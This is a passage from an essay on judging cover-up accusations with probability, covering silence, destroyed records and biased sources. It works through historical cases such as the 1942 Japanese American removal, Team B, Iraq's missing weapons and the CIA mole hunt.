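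This holds only under strict conditions. The party must have the proof, and everybody must know that it does. It must be able to publish the proof without harm or expense, and the proof must be impossible to fake. An innocent health agency may not meet all of these conditions. It may never have commissioned an audit, the audit may name patients, or its lawyers may forbid comment during a lawsuit. The blog post adds that an innocent party may also stay silent because it does not know what its audience wants to hear. An audit showing that staff had checked every doubtful report twice might reassure some readers and alarm others.

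People can also be too trusting of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a game in which one player had private information and could reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough when information was withheld, at least until they had received repeated feedback. Outside the laboratory, it is harder to know whether the silent party has any information to withhold, so the size of the error there is uncertain.

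Suppose the health agency has commissioned an audit and hasn't released it. Assume an innocent agency would release its audit 80 per cent of the time and a guilty one never would. The probability of silence is then 1 if the agency is guilty and 0.2 if it is innocent, a likelihood ratio of 5. Someone who initially thought the agency was 10 per cent likely to be guilty has odds of 1 to 9, which become 5 to 9, or a probability of about 36 per cent.

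Among 1,000 agencies in this position, 100 are guilty and all of them stay silent. Of the 900 innocent ones, 720 publish and 180 don't. So 100 of the 280 silent agencies are guilty, and silence raises the probability of guilt from 10% to about 36%. The averaging rule holds here too, because publication would have reduced that probability to zero.

The result depends on what innocent and guilty agencies would do, as the table shows for a prior of 10 per cent.

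| Innocent agencies that publish | Guilty agencies that publish a doctored audit | Likelihood ratio of silence | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | none | 5 | 36% |
| 80% | 30% | 3.5 | 28% |
| 10% | none | 1.1 | 11% |
| none | none | 1 | 10% |

Most arguments about a refusal to publish are about how often an agency with nothing to hide would refuse. Martin assumes that such an agency would always open its files, and the agency's defenders assume that no public body ever does. Both sides could look up what other agencies did when they faced similar accusations. If eight in ten published their audits, Martin has a strong point.

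A denial is weak evidence either way, because almost every accused agency issues one. If 99 per cent of innocent agencies and 95 per cent of guilty ones would deny the accusation, a denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.96 and lowers a 10 per cent belief in guilt to 9.6 per cent. Failure to deny is five times as probable from a guilty agency, so it raises the same belief to 36 per cent.

### Neither confirm nor deny

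If an organization stays silent in every case, people can learn nothing from its silence. The best-known example is what Americans still call a Glomar response, after the ship *Hughes Glomar Explorer*. In 1974 the CIA used the ship, which was supposedly built for mining the seabed, to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific. After the story came out in 1975, the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for the CIA's records of its attempts to keep the press from publishing it. The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed.

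The reply makes sense only as a general rule. Suppose the CIA said "we have no such records" whenever that was true and refused to answer only when it had some. Every refusal would then reveal that records exist. Because the agency refuses in both cases, a refusal is equally probable whether or not it has records, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the questioner learns nothing. The CIA therefore has to refuse even when a true denial would help it.

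A refusal to confirm or deny a claim becomes evidence when an agency makes exceptions. If the agency always refuses when it has something to hide, but issues a truthful denial in half of the cases where it has nothing to hide, a refusal is twice as likely when it is hiding something. A refusal should then raise a belief of 10 per cent to about 18 per cent. Public statements by officials can also undermine a policy of refusing to answer. In 2013 a US appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had any records on drone strikes, because the president and other senior officials had already discussed the strikes in public.

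An agency gives a true Glomar response when it refuses to confirm or deny that records exist, and would refuse whether or not they did. The response is therefore not evidence of guilt or innocence, but the timing of the rule can be. An intelligence service that has given everyone the same answer for decades has an obvious reason for it, whatever it did in this case. If a health agency adopts the rule in the week after an accusation, that is some evidence of guilt, because guilty agencies are more likely to make that choice.

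### Destroyed records

In 1722 a chimney sweep's boy named Armory sued a goldsmith in an English court. Armory had found a jewel and taken it to the goldsmith's shop for valuation, where an apprentice removed the stones and gave back the empty socket. The goldsmith did not produce the stones in court, so the judge told the jury to presume they were of the finest quality and set the damages accordingly. Lawyers call the loss or destruction of evidence spoliation, and courts still sometimes let juries assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its loss. The reasoning is that someone who destroys evidence usually knows what it is, and people seldom destroy what would help them.

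That reasoning fails when records were lost through carelessness. Under a US federal rule in force since 2015, a judge may tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to keep them from the other side. A careless clerk loses helpful and harmful files alike, so the loss has a likelihood ratio near 1. The same is true of shredding all correspondence after seven years on a published schedule.

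Selective destruction after an accusation is much more suspicious, but people tend to conclude too much about what the files contained. Suppose 1,000 agencies face Martin's accusation and 100 of them did bury reports of deaths. Of the other 900, suppose 90 have something else to hide, such as a rigged contract. If 30 per cent of agencies with a secret of either kind destroy files, and 2 per cent of those with no secret do so through bad luck or bad judgement, the result is:

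- 30 agencies that buried the reports;
- 27 that were hiding something else;
- about 16 that were hiding nothing.

Of these 73 agencies, 57 (78 per cent) were hiding something, but only 30 (41 per cent) were hiding what Martin accuses the agency of. On these figures, the destroyed files should raise the probability of his accusation from 10 per cent to 41 per cent. He should also think it fairly likely that the agency was hiding something else. Facts about the missing files can distinguish between these possibilities. A gap that covers only the blood thinner, in the months after its approval, is far more probable if the agency buried the reports than if it was hiding a rigged contract.

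One of Nixon's White House tapes, which recorded a conversation with his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, three days after the Watergate arrests, has eighteen and a half minutes of buzzing in it. Nixon's secretary said she might have erased about five minutes by accident. In 1974 a panel of experts reported that somebody had made at least five separate erasures, which is much harder to explain as an accident. Haldeman's notes show that the two men had discussed Watergate. We can reasonably conclude that somebody wanted part of the conversation gone, but nobody has recovered the words, and the case against Nixon rested on the tapes that survived.

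### What to learn from a source that may lie

As a last resort, Martin says that the agency lies, so nothing it publishes can count as evidence. Even if it does lie sometimes, its statements still have likelihood ratios, because a dishonest source finds some lies much riskier than others.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander develops this idea in *Bounded Distrust* (2022). He is a liberal who distrusts Fox News, but he would believe its live footage of a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium. The channel slants its coverage, but inventing a shooting would go far beyond anything he has known it to do, and would cause a scandal. His example from the other side is a *Washington Post* article which suggested that Abraham Lincoln admired Karl Marx. The article claimed that Lincoln was almost certainly reading Marx regularly, since he read a newspaper that printed Marx. It misled its readers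 even though most of its statements were literally true.

Alexander thinks people can learn a lot from a biased source if they know how far it will mislead them. In his account of the Soviet Union, when the government announced a "good" harvest, experienced listeners noticed that it had not said "glorious" and prepared for famine. People who took the announcements literally lost everything, and afterwards disbelieved the government even when the harvest really was glorious. He doesn't blame them, and says universal distrust may be safer than universal belief for anyone who can't read the signals. Martin may have become distrustful in this way.

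The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Bounded Distrust* (2022). He agrees that sources have limits and that knowing them is useful, but he thinks the limits Alexander describes mostly held in 1995 and no longer do. He attributes this to how few consequences American media and scientific authorities faced for false statements during the pandemic. He also warns that a source may decide that one occasion is important enough to sacrifice its whole reputation for a lie.

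He still believes the Yankee Stadium report, for reasons that can easily be applied to other claims. The report makes a specific physical claim that others could quickly show to be false. The channel has live footage and would suffer serious consequences for an error. It doesn't usually tell this kind of lie and has no political motive to invent a mass shooting. If the footage were missing and the channel liked to report mass shootings, his confidence would drop from near certainty to about 95 per cent.

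Both men argue from examples, and neither has measured how often officials or journalists make flatly false statements of checkable fact. One such statement came in March 2013, when a senator asked James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. He said no, and added "not wittingly". Three months later, leaked documents showed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Bounded distrust therefore gives a likelihood ratio that may be high but is never infinite, and it should be lower when the speaker expects the truth to stay classified.

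The most useful statements from a suspect source are those that damage it. US courts generally bar second-hand testimony, but they allow some statements that were so harmful to the speaker's own interests that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them. If the health agency admits that it lost forty death reports, it almost certainly did lose them, because an agency that had lost none would have no reason to say it had. But the admission doesn't show that the agency has disclosed everything, and it may have lost four hundred. In March 1973, for example, Nixon and his aides discussed what one of them called a "modified limited hang out", releasing part of the Watergate story to protect the rest.

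The exact wording of official claims can also help. Mowshowitz's shorter guide, *How to Bounded Distrust* (2023), advises readers to assume that a writer with an agenda has made the strongest claim that the rules allow. If the agency states that "the central database contains no record of such deaths", it is fair to ask why it didn't say that nobody reported any. The reports may have reached a regional office, or somebody may have deleted them. Mowshowitz cautions that the phrase is a clue only if it departs from the source's usual style, and that lawyers sometimes insist on odd wording. An accuser who reads hedged denials as evasions and plain denials as lies lets no denial count against the accusation, as Spee's witch-hunters did.

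Nobody seems to have tested this kind of reading properly. A commenter on the guide tried it on a Reuters report about the storming of government buildings in Brazil in January 2023. The report never mentioned frightened staff, so the commenter inferred that the buildings had been empty, then found another report that Congress had been in recess. That is one success, but the commenter also said that a different inference from the same article would have looked like a crazy conspiracy theory coming from somebody else. A second commenter proposed a trial in which volunteers would read articles with and without the rules and then check their guesses. Until someone runs one, it would be unwise to give much weight to a single odd phrase.

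### Rivals with a motive to expose

A reader who trusts no single source can still learn from what rival sources do. After the 2020 US presidential election, the Associated Press reviewed six contested states, where voters had cast 25.6 million ballots, and found 473 questionable ones. Mowshowitz is very confident that nobody rigged the election but gives this review little weight. Even if there had been fraud, he would have expected the Associated Press to find nothing, because somebody else would already have found anything its method could detect. In the search formula, d was therefore close to zero.

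He is convinced by the behaviour of the people who wanted to find fraud. Many of them looked hard, and news outlets on Donald Trump's side would gladly have published anything they found. Trump himself promised proof for more than a year and never produced it. His silence about the details would have been very improbable if the proof had existed, so it has a low likelihood ratio. Nobody has to trust the *Washington Post*, the Associated Press or the election officials to accept this argument.

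A rival's silence is evidence against a cover-up only if the rival could have seen the evidence of one and would have gained by revealing it. Foreign regulators that approved the same blood thinner have their own reports of deaths, and they have little reason to protect Martin's agency unless they made the same mistake. A company that sells a competing drug has a strong motive to reveal a cover-up, although it may keep quiet if its own record is no better.

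Agreement between opponents is usually good evidence too, but it can mislead when both gain from the same falsehood. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's guide gives the example of a small terrorist group and the government fighting it. The group exaggerates its strength to look important, and the government exaggerates it too, to get money and powers, so a reader may wrongly take their agreement as settling the claim. The commenter advises looking for a third party whose interests neither side shares. In Martin's case, the agency and the drug's manufacturer both want the drug to be safe, so their agreement is weak evidence. The lawyers for patients' families want to find deaths, so it would be worth asking them what they have found.

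## What happened when governments reasoned this way?

Martin's suspicion does the health agency little harm because, unlike a government, he can't search its offices or lock up its director. In four American cases, one from the Second World War, two from the Cold War and one from 2002, officials expected to find a hidden threat, found little or nothing, and took the lack of evidence as a sign that somebody was hiding it well.

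### No sabotage in California, 1942

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, many Americans expected sabotage on the Pacific coast. They believed that sympathisers inside Norway had helped Germany invade, and they feared the same from the more than 100,000 people of Japanese descent on the coast. About two thirds of those in California were American citizens by birth. Ten weeks into the war, nobody had reported any sabotage.

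General John DeWitt, who commanded the army in the western states, recommended on 14 February 1942 that the government remove people of Japanese descent from the West Coast. He called the lack of sabotage to date "a disturbing and confirming indication" that it would come. President Roosevelt signed the order authorizing the removal on 19 February. Two days later Earl Warren, California's attorney general, made the same argument as DeWitt to a congressional committee.

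According to the transcript, *National Defense Migration*, Warren said some people inferred from the absence of sabotage that the enemy had planned none. He called the quiet "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and said it convinced him, more than perhaps any other factor, that sabotage was coming on a date already fixed. The chairman, John Tolan, suggested the saboteurs would be "fools to tip their hands now". Warren agreed, reasoning that a few scattered incidents would have put everyone on alert and spoiled the real attack.

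A quiet period makes a disciplined plot more likely relative to a careless one, but it also makes it less likely that there is any plot. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official gives a 5 per cent chance to a disciplined plot whose members are waiting for a signal, 5 per cent to a careless plot, and 90 per cent to no plot. Ten quiet weeks are certain if the plotters are disciplined or don't exist, but only 20 per cent likely if they are careless. In 1,000 such situations, all ten weeks would be quiet in 50 with a disciplined plot, 10 with a careless plot and 900 with no plot. Among these quiet cases, disciplined plots make up five sixths of all plots, up from half, but the chance of any plot has fallen from 10 per cent to about 6 (60 in 960).

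The absence of sabotage could have been evidence of a plot only if a community without one would probably have produced some sabotage by then, perhaps by a few angry people acting alone. Warren did not argue this. He would presumably have treated real sabotage as proof of a plot, but sabotage and its absence can't both make a plot more likely. His argument applied equally to German and Italian residents, who had also committed no sabotage on the coast, yet he did not call that ominous. He told the committee that the authorities had ways of testing the loyalty of "the Caucasian race" but could form no sound opinion of the Japanese.

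Warren also had more ordinary evidence. He had asked the state's district attorneys to map land that Japanese residents owned or farmed, and the maps showed farms beside airfields, oil fields, power lines and aircraft factories. The Santa Ynez Valley had equally good land but nothing of military value, and no Japanese farmed there. Associations of Japanese residents had also sent money to Japan's army before the war. When a congressman asked whether the farmers might have chosen land near factories because they expected its price to rise, Warren conceded that it was possible but doubted it.

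Warren added that he had asked about forty district attorneys and forty sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever brought them information about disloyalty, and none could remember a case. German and Italian residents did bring such tips, so the contrast was meaningful. But Warren had also complained that local officers were under orders to leave such matters to the FBI, and the federal services did have Japanese American informants. *Executive Order 9066*, a chapter of a federal commission's review of the policy forty years later, describes the network that Lieutenant Commander K. D. Ringle of naval intelligence had built and shared with the FBI. When Ringle wanted the membership list of one pro-Japanese society, his informants delivered its original books within three days.

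Ringle thought that about 3 per cent of the ethnic Japanese in the country, some 3,500 people, might act as saboteurs or spies, and that the authorities could identify them one by one. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, believed that the demand for mass removal came from political pressure. But DeWitt's headquarters believed almost any rumour. Hoover mocked the army for reporting sabotage of power lines when cattle had been scratching their backs on the wires. Radio experts from the Federal Communications Commission found that the army and navy had been reporting each other's broadcasts as Japanese.

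Warren's theory did predict that sabotage would accompany an attack, and Pearl Harbor had already tested that prediction. The FBI's chief agent in Honolulu testified that nobody had committed sabotage there during the raid. But Navy Secretary Frank Knox had wrongly told reporters that a fifth column had done very effective work in Hawaii. The army's new commander there, Delos Emmons, soon told the islanders in a broadcast that there had been hardly any sabotage. Nobody at the highest level of the government promptly repudiated Knox's claim, though, and Tolan was still repeating it at his hearings.

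A smaller test came on 23 February, when a vessel that witnesses took for a Japanese submarine fired some fifteen shells at an oil installation near Santa Barbara. *At the Discretion of the Appropriate Military Commander*, part of a history by the agency that later ran the camps, quotes Hoover's account that investigators looked into reports of signal lights on shore and found nothing, though army planes had dropped numerous flares while hunting for submarines. Members of Congress repeated the rumours and demanded that the government move all Japanese residents into camps. Louis Goldblatt, a trade union official, had told Tolan's committee that the authorities should judge a Japanese American's loyalty exactly as they would judge an Italian's or a German's. Tolan told him that he would make "a very dangerous talker".

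The army removed more than 100,000 people from the coast and sent most of them to camps in remote parts of the interior. The removal also ended any chance of testing the theory, because people could now take continued quiet on the coast as proof that the policy had worked.

The government conceded in every later review that it had no evidence of sabotage or spying by Japanese Americans on the West Coast before the removal. Mainland courts convicted few people as illegal agents of Japan, and most of them were not of Japanese descent. Irving Mayfield, a naval intelligence officer in Hawaii, had reasoned that Japan might avoid using the people Americans would suspect. When DeWitt published his final report, the Justice Department's Edward Ennis objected to its "numerous false statements", including a claim of radio contact between the shore and submarines, and advised government lawyers not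 to cite it. In *General DeWitt's report on the Japanese evacuation* (Office of the Attorney General, 1944), Attorney General Francis Biddle drily called its opening chapters "fairly enthusiastic" about the danger. Warren wrote in his memoirs that he deeply regretted his part.

### Team B and the submarine detector, 1976

In 1976 the director of the CIA agreed to an experiment in which a panel of outsiders under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, would go through the evidence behind the yearly national estimate of Soviet nuclear forces and see whether it supported a more alarming conclusion. The organisers chose people they knew took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did, and gave them twelve weeks. The panel, known as Team B, produced *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), a secret paper that the CIA has since released.

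One part dealt with the hunt for American missile submarines, which were the hardest part of the US nuclear force to destroy because nobody could find them. Navies mostly find submarines by sound. Soviet sonar was poor, so from the 1960s the Soviet Union spent heavily on other methods, such as sensing a submarine's wake or its effect on the earth's magnetic field. American analysts acknowledged this effort but judged that it would not work on the scale required. The 1975 estimate gave the Soviets "little potential" for success in the open ocean over the next ten years.

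After reviewing the heavy Soviet spending, Team B wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some such systems and would soon deploy more. Team B therefore considered it illogical to forecast ten years without success.

Team B's starting point was sensible, because a country that spends heavily on a device for ten years will often end up with one. But nobody had seen this device, and failed research explains that better than secrecy does, unless the secrecy is perfect. If the spending had made Team B confident enough beforehand, they could still have thought a hidden system more likely than not, but the lack of sightings should have made them less confident.

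In fairness, they wrote only that the Soviets "could" have deployed something. They also asked for a review by neutral experts, and concluded that until then they were sure only that the chances of Soviet success "are not zero". The estimate they were attacking had referred to "little potential", which isn't zero either, so the two sides were closer on this point than the tone suggests.

Elsewhere, Team B came closer to making its view impossible to test. The CIA thought that a new Soviet bomber, which NATO called the Backfire, was meant for targets in Europe and China. Team B admitted that the evidence fitted this, since the Soviets had few tanker aircraft to refuel it, flew it on short missions and did not base it for flights to America. But it suggested that the bomber's real purpose might not become clear until more were in service. Team B also took what Soviet leaders told their own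 people as sincere, and assumed that anything different they said privately to Westerners was meant to influence foreign opinion. There is some sense in this, because a government harms itself by misleading its own officials, but it left Soviet officials with no way to reassure Americans.

Team B had reasons for distrust. Estimates in the 1960s had repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would build, and a source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970 had recently shown that the budget was twice what American analysts thought.

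The Soviets did fit some of their attack submarines with a wake detector known as SOKS (GeoGarage, 2017), so detecting submarines without relying on sound was possible. But it doesn't seem to have put the American submarine force at risk. In 1993 Eleanor Chelimsky of the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported on a study that had drawn on some 250 technical reports. She testified that submerged missile submarines were "essentially invulnerable", that they were even harder to detect than people generally understood, and that no technology in sight would change this (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Evaluation of the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Triad*, 1994).

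The Backfire ended up in the regional role the CIA had expected, according to the agency's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. Team B had forecast that perhaps 500 would be built by early 1984. *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, a Los Angeles Times opinion piece, puts the number actually deployed by then at 235. It also reports that a Senate committee criticised the panel's political make-up in 1978, and that a 1989 review found the CIA's annual estimates had substantially overestimated the Soviet threat. It is hard to say how much of that overestimate came from Team B. An admiring introduction to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* credits the exercise with changing how the CIA judged the Soviet Union.

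### Iraq's missing weapons, 2002 and 2003

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies reported that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had mobile plants for making biological weapons, and probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. The Iraq Survey Group, a large team of specialists, then searched the country and found no revived nuclear programme, no mobile plants and no substantial stocks. A presidential commission led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman investigated the error. Its *Case Study* of Iraq, published in 2005, concluded that almost the only thing the agencies had got right was that Iraq had missiles that could fly further than the United Nations allowed.

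The agencies had made the opposite mistake before the Gulf War of 1991, when they badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. In November 1990 analysts had seen no sign of a formal, coordinated nuclear weapons programme and judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the war they learned from defectors and other sources that the programme was large and sophisticated, and that Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected. Iraq then kept deceiving UN inspectors. The analysts of 2002 therefore knew from experience that Iraq could have an undetected weapons programme, and the commission did not blame them for suspecting that it still had one.

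The commission blamed analysts for letting the suspicion harden into a presumption. They began to ask for evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons, and some took contrary information as a sign that Iraq was still hiding them. The clearest example concerned a purchase of high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for a bomb. Yet the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in ordinary rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a "cover story". The commission concluded that they had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved".

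The tubes' match with a rocket was evidence that they were for rockets, even though Iraq could have been using rockets as a cover story. A buyer of centrifuge parts who wanted that cover would have had to find tubes that suited a centrifuge and also matched a rocket, while tubes bought for rockets would match anyway. Suppose the match was certain if the tubes were for rockets and had a one-in-five chance if they were for centrifuges. An analyst who began 80 per cent sure of centrifuges should then have dropped to 44 per cent. Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets was almost no evidence either way, since Iraq would have said it in both cases. The Survey Group later concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

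The same presumption made weak evidence look strong. Nearly everything the agencies believed about the mobile plants came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. CIA analysts gave his reports too much weight because the reports agreed with what they already thought.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*, UN inspectors who returned to Iraq before the invasion found neither stocks nor revived programmes, but could not account for some of the old chemical and biological material. This looked like evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons, and only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew about some of those decisions. The Survey Group also reported that Saddam had wanted Iran, his enemy, to think he might still be armed. An innocent party will publish proof of its innocence only if it has that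 proof and wants to be believed, and neither condition fully held for Iraq.

Some officials doubted the case. The State Department's intelligence bureau formally disagreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and its head told senior members of the administration that it might not be. The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgments, but it did not look into how politicians used the intelligence. It also described a workplace that did not encourage scepticism. A Department of Energy analyst said the department had backed the nuclear judgment because it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise.

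The invasion made a thorough search for weapons possible, at enormous expense. Some people still defended the theory for a while afterwards. In October 2003 James Clapper, then head of the US agency that analysed satellite images, said he believed that Iraq had moved weapons material to Syria before the war.

### The hunt for Soviet agents in the CIA

James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974, had better reason than most people to suspect an elaborate deception. In the 1920s the Soviet secret police had set up a fake resistance movement, the Trust, which fooled Russian exiles and Western spies for years. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and friend who regularly had lunch with Angleton in Washington, had spied for the Soviets since the 1930s and fled to Moscow in 1963.

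In December 1961 Anatoliy Golitsyn defected to the CIA from the KGB, the Soviet security service. He told the Americans that the KGB had an agent inside the CIA and would send false defectors to discredit him. Angleton believed him, so anyone who contradicted Golitsyn seemed to confirm what he had said.

Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, contradicted him. Nosenko had first approached the CIA in Geneva in 1962 and defected in February 1964, less than three months after Kennedy's assassination. He said that he had handled the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union, and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald. This was what Moscow would have wanted the Americans to hear. Nosenko had also lied to the CIA about his rank, which he exaggerated, and about a telegram ordering him home, which he invented so that the agency would take him in at once.

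These were good reasons for questioning him hard, and his defenders had to explain them. They said he was vain and frightened and had wanted to seem important. But Nosenko had also helped the Americans find dozens of microphones in their Moscow embassy and given them leads to real spies. The officers who thought he was a plant replied that the KGB had sacrificed these secrets to make him look genuine, since Golitsyn had probably given some of them away already. They therefore treated both his false statements and his true ones as evidence that he was a plant.

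The reply about bait is plausible, because intelligence services do give away true information to build up a false source. It can also be tested, at least in principle, by asking how much the KGB would have been willing to lose. The more valuable the information, the less likely the KGB gave it up on purpose, and the more it should count in Nosenko's favor. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who reviewed the arguments in the agency's internal journal in 1987, treated this test as one of five ways of judging the case.

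The CIA's Soviet division locked Nosenko up in April 1964 and held him for more than three years without charge. He spent about two of those years in a windowless concrete cell that the agency had built for him. John Hart, who reviewed the case for the CIA in the 1970s, told a congressional committee in 1978 that the officers had planned to tell Nosenko he had failed his first lie-detector test whatever the result. Meanwhile, Angleton's staff and others investigated dozens of CIA officers as possible Soviet agents. They found none but ruined several careers, and in 1980 Congress passed a law letting the agency compensate people it had wronged.

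Bruce Solie, a CIA security officer, reviewed the evidence again and concluded in 1968 that Nosenko was a real defector. The agency accepted this, paid Nosenko, and employed him as a consultant. After the Cold War, Oleg Kalugin and other former KGB officers also said that he had been genuine. Tennent Bagley, one of Nosenko's first handlers, was never persuaded, and argued in a 2007 book that the KGB had sent him.

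Golitsyn went much further, claiming that the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China was a sham to lull the West. He still claimed this after the two countries' soldiers fought on their border in 1969. In 1974 Clare Edward Petty, a member of Angleton's own staff, applied the same reasoning to Angleton. Petty had noticed that Angleton had found no Soviet agent in years of looking, and that his suspicions had crippled the CIA's work against the Soviet Union. He argued that Angleton might be the agent. The agency found nothing to support this, and Angleton lost his job that December, when a newspaper exposed the CIA's spying on Americans at home.

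The KGB did later acquire a very damaging agent in the CIA. Aldrich Ames began selling secrets in 1985 and was not arrested until 1994. People who studied the delay often attributed it partly to the reaction against Angleton's hunt.

### What the four cases share and where they differ

In each case, officials started with a belief about what a clever enemy would do and used it to interpret the evidence. None of them explicitly claimed that the enemy's secrecy was perfect, but they reached nearly the same position by treating each piece of contrary evidence as something the enemy had arranged.

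Their grounds for suspicion varied widely. The grounds were strongest for Iraq, whose government had recently hidden the same kind of weapon from the same agencies. Soviet deception was just as real, but the Trust and Philby were not evidence about Nosenko, and his known lies had other likely explanations. Team B had spending figures and a record of low estimates. DeWitt and Warren had a surprise attack by a foreign navy, a false story from Hawaii, and a conviction that race decided loyalty. DeWitt told a Justice Department official that he had no confidence whatever in the loyalty of Japanese Americans born in the United States.

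The officials also differed in how much they concluded. Team B said a hidden system was possible and asked for a review. In 2002 most agencies gave their judgment on the nuclear programme only "moderate confidence", though the wording gave policymakers little idea of how thin the evidence was. DeWitt and Warren asked the government to act on their conclusion at once, and the people harmed by the mistake had no say in the decision.

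Sunstein and Vermeule wrote mainly about citizens who distrust their government, but the believers in these cases were generals, an attorney general, professors with top-secret clearances and the heads of intelligence staffs. They had far more information than Martin will ever have. Some of their colleagues, including Ringle, Solie and the State Department's analysts, interpreted the same evidence better. They trusted the enemy no more than the believers did, but they looked at particular people and objects and asked what they would expect to see if the suspicion were wrong.

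I chose these cases because the officials turned out to be mistaken, or probably mistaken, so the cases can't show how often such suspicion is justified. Officials have also been wrongly reassured when they found nothing, as with Iraq in 1990. The presidential commission reported that American agencies had failed to see how far al-Qaeda's work on biological weapons had got before the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The analysts of 2002 therefore had reason to wonder whether Iraq was deceiving the inspectors. They explained the lack of evidence by doubting that the inspectors were seeing what was there, and in 1991 the inspectors really had been missing things.

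## When is it reasonable to explain away contrary evidence?

The analysts who thought in 2002 that Iraq was fooling the inspectors were wrong, but the people who thought in 1972 that the White House was fooling the Watergate investigators were right, although at first they had little evidence. In August 1972 President Nixon told reporters that his counsel, John Dean, had investigated the break-in and that nobody then working in the White House was involved. In September a grand jury charged the five burglars and two men who had directed them, and the Justice Department said it had no evidence to charge anyone else. Dean later testified that he had made no such investigation. The White House tapes later showed that six days after the arrests, Nixon had approved a plan to have the CIA tell the FBI to stay out of part of the case.

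Keeley uses Watergate to argue against applying Popper's falsifiability test strictly to accusations. Neutrinos are hard to detect because they pass through almost everything, whereas Nixon and Oliver North were trying not to be caught and had a government's resources for misleading investigators. North was the White House aide at the centre of the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the money to supply rebels in Nicaragua. Keeley thinks strict falsificationists would have dropped the accusations too early and might have left the plots undiscovered. In his view, falsifiability is a fair requirement only when there is no reason to think that powerful people are steering the investigation.

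The argument is good, but it shows only that a contrary finding need not end the inquiry. A reporter who gave the accusation against the White House an even chance of being true in August 1972 could have lowered that to one in three after the Justice Department's statement and still kept investigating. It is harder to say how strongly a person may go on believing the accusation, because that depends on how much the contrary finding counts against the accusation and how much it counts against the people who produced the finding.

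### Sharing the blame

An accusation rarely predicts anything by itself. If the health agency buried reports of deaths, the auditor will find signs of it only if the auditor is honest, looks in the right files and can tell when a report is missing. Philosophers call such background assumptions auxiliary hypotheses. A failed prediction shows only that the accusation or at least one of these assumptions is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics, writing that a physicist "can never subject an isolated hypothesis to experimental test" (quoted in Gershman, 2018, *How to never be wrong*). The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the idea to all beliefs about the world, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine thesis.

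Martin can therefore keep his accusation and stop trusting the auditor without breaking any rule of logic. Probability theory is stricter because it also determines how much confidence he should lose in each.

Suppose an official inquiry into the agency reports no proof of wrongdoing. Call the accusation H, and the assumption that the inquiry was honest and thorough A. For simplicity, assume that an honest inquiry always finds proof if the agency is guilty. Otherwise no proof appears, because an innocent agency has left none and a dishonest inquiry would not report it. Martin is now 90 per cent sure of H, while Tom thinks it is 10 per cent likely. Both think the inquiry is 60 per cent likely to be honest, whether or not the agency is guilty. Each would expect 1,000 cases like this one to divide as follows.

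| | Martin | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty agency, honest inquiry | 540 | 60 |
| Guilty agency, dishonest inquiry | 360 | 40 |
| Innocent agency, honest inquiry | 60 | 540 |
| Innocent agency, dishonest inquiry | 40 | 360 |
| Belief in guilt after no proof | 360 of 460, or 78% | 40 of 940, or 4% |
| Belief that the inquiry was honest | 60 of 460, or 13% | 540 of 940, or 57% |

The report rules out only the first row. Martin's belief in the agency's guilt falls from 90 to 78 per cent, and his trust in the inquiry drops from 60 to 13 per cent. Tom's belief falls from 10 to 4 per cent, and his trust in the inquiry hardly changes.

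Tom and Martin have both reasoned correctly. Each multiplied his odds that the agency was guilty by 0.4, the chance that such an inquiry would clear a guilty agency. They had the same opinion of the inquiry that morning, but Martin is now nearly sure it was a whitewash, while Tom still thinks it was probably honest. Martin's distrust follows from his initial 90 percent confidence that the agency was guilty, even if it sounds like prejudice. He would go wrong only if he attributed the result entirely to a whitewash and stayed at 90 percent.

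The philosopher Michael Strevens published the general formula in 2001, and Gershman uses it to explain why beliefs survive bad news:

P(H if no proof) = P(H) × (1 − P(A if H)) / (1 − P(A if H) × P(H))

This holds only if the finding matters solely because it shows that the hypothesis H and the auxiliary assumption A can't both be true, and philosophers have argued about how often that is so.

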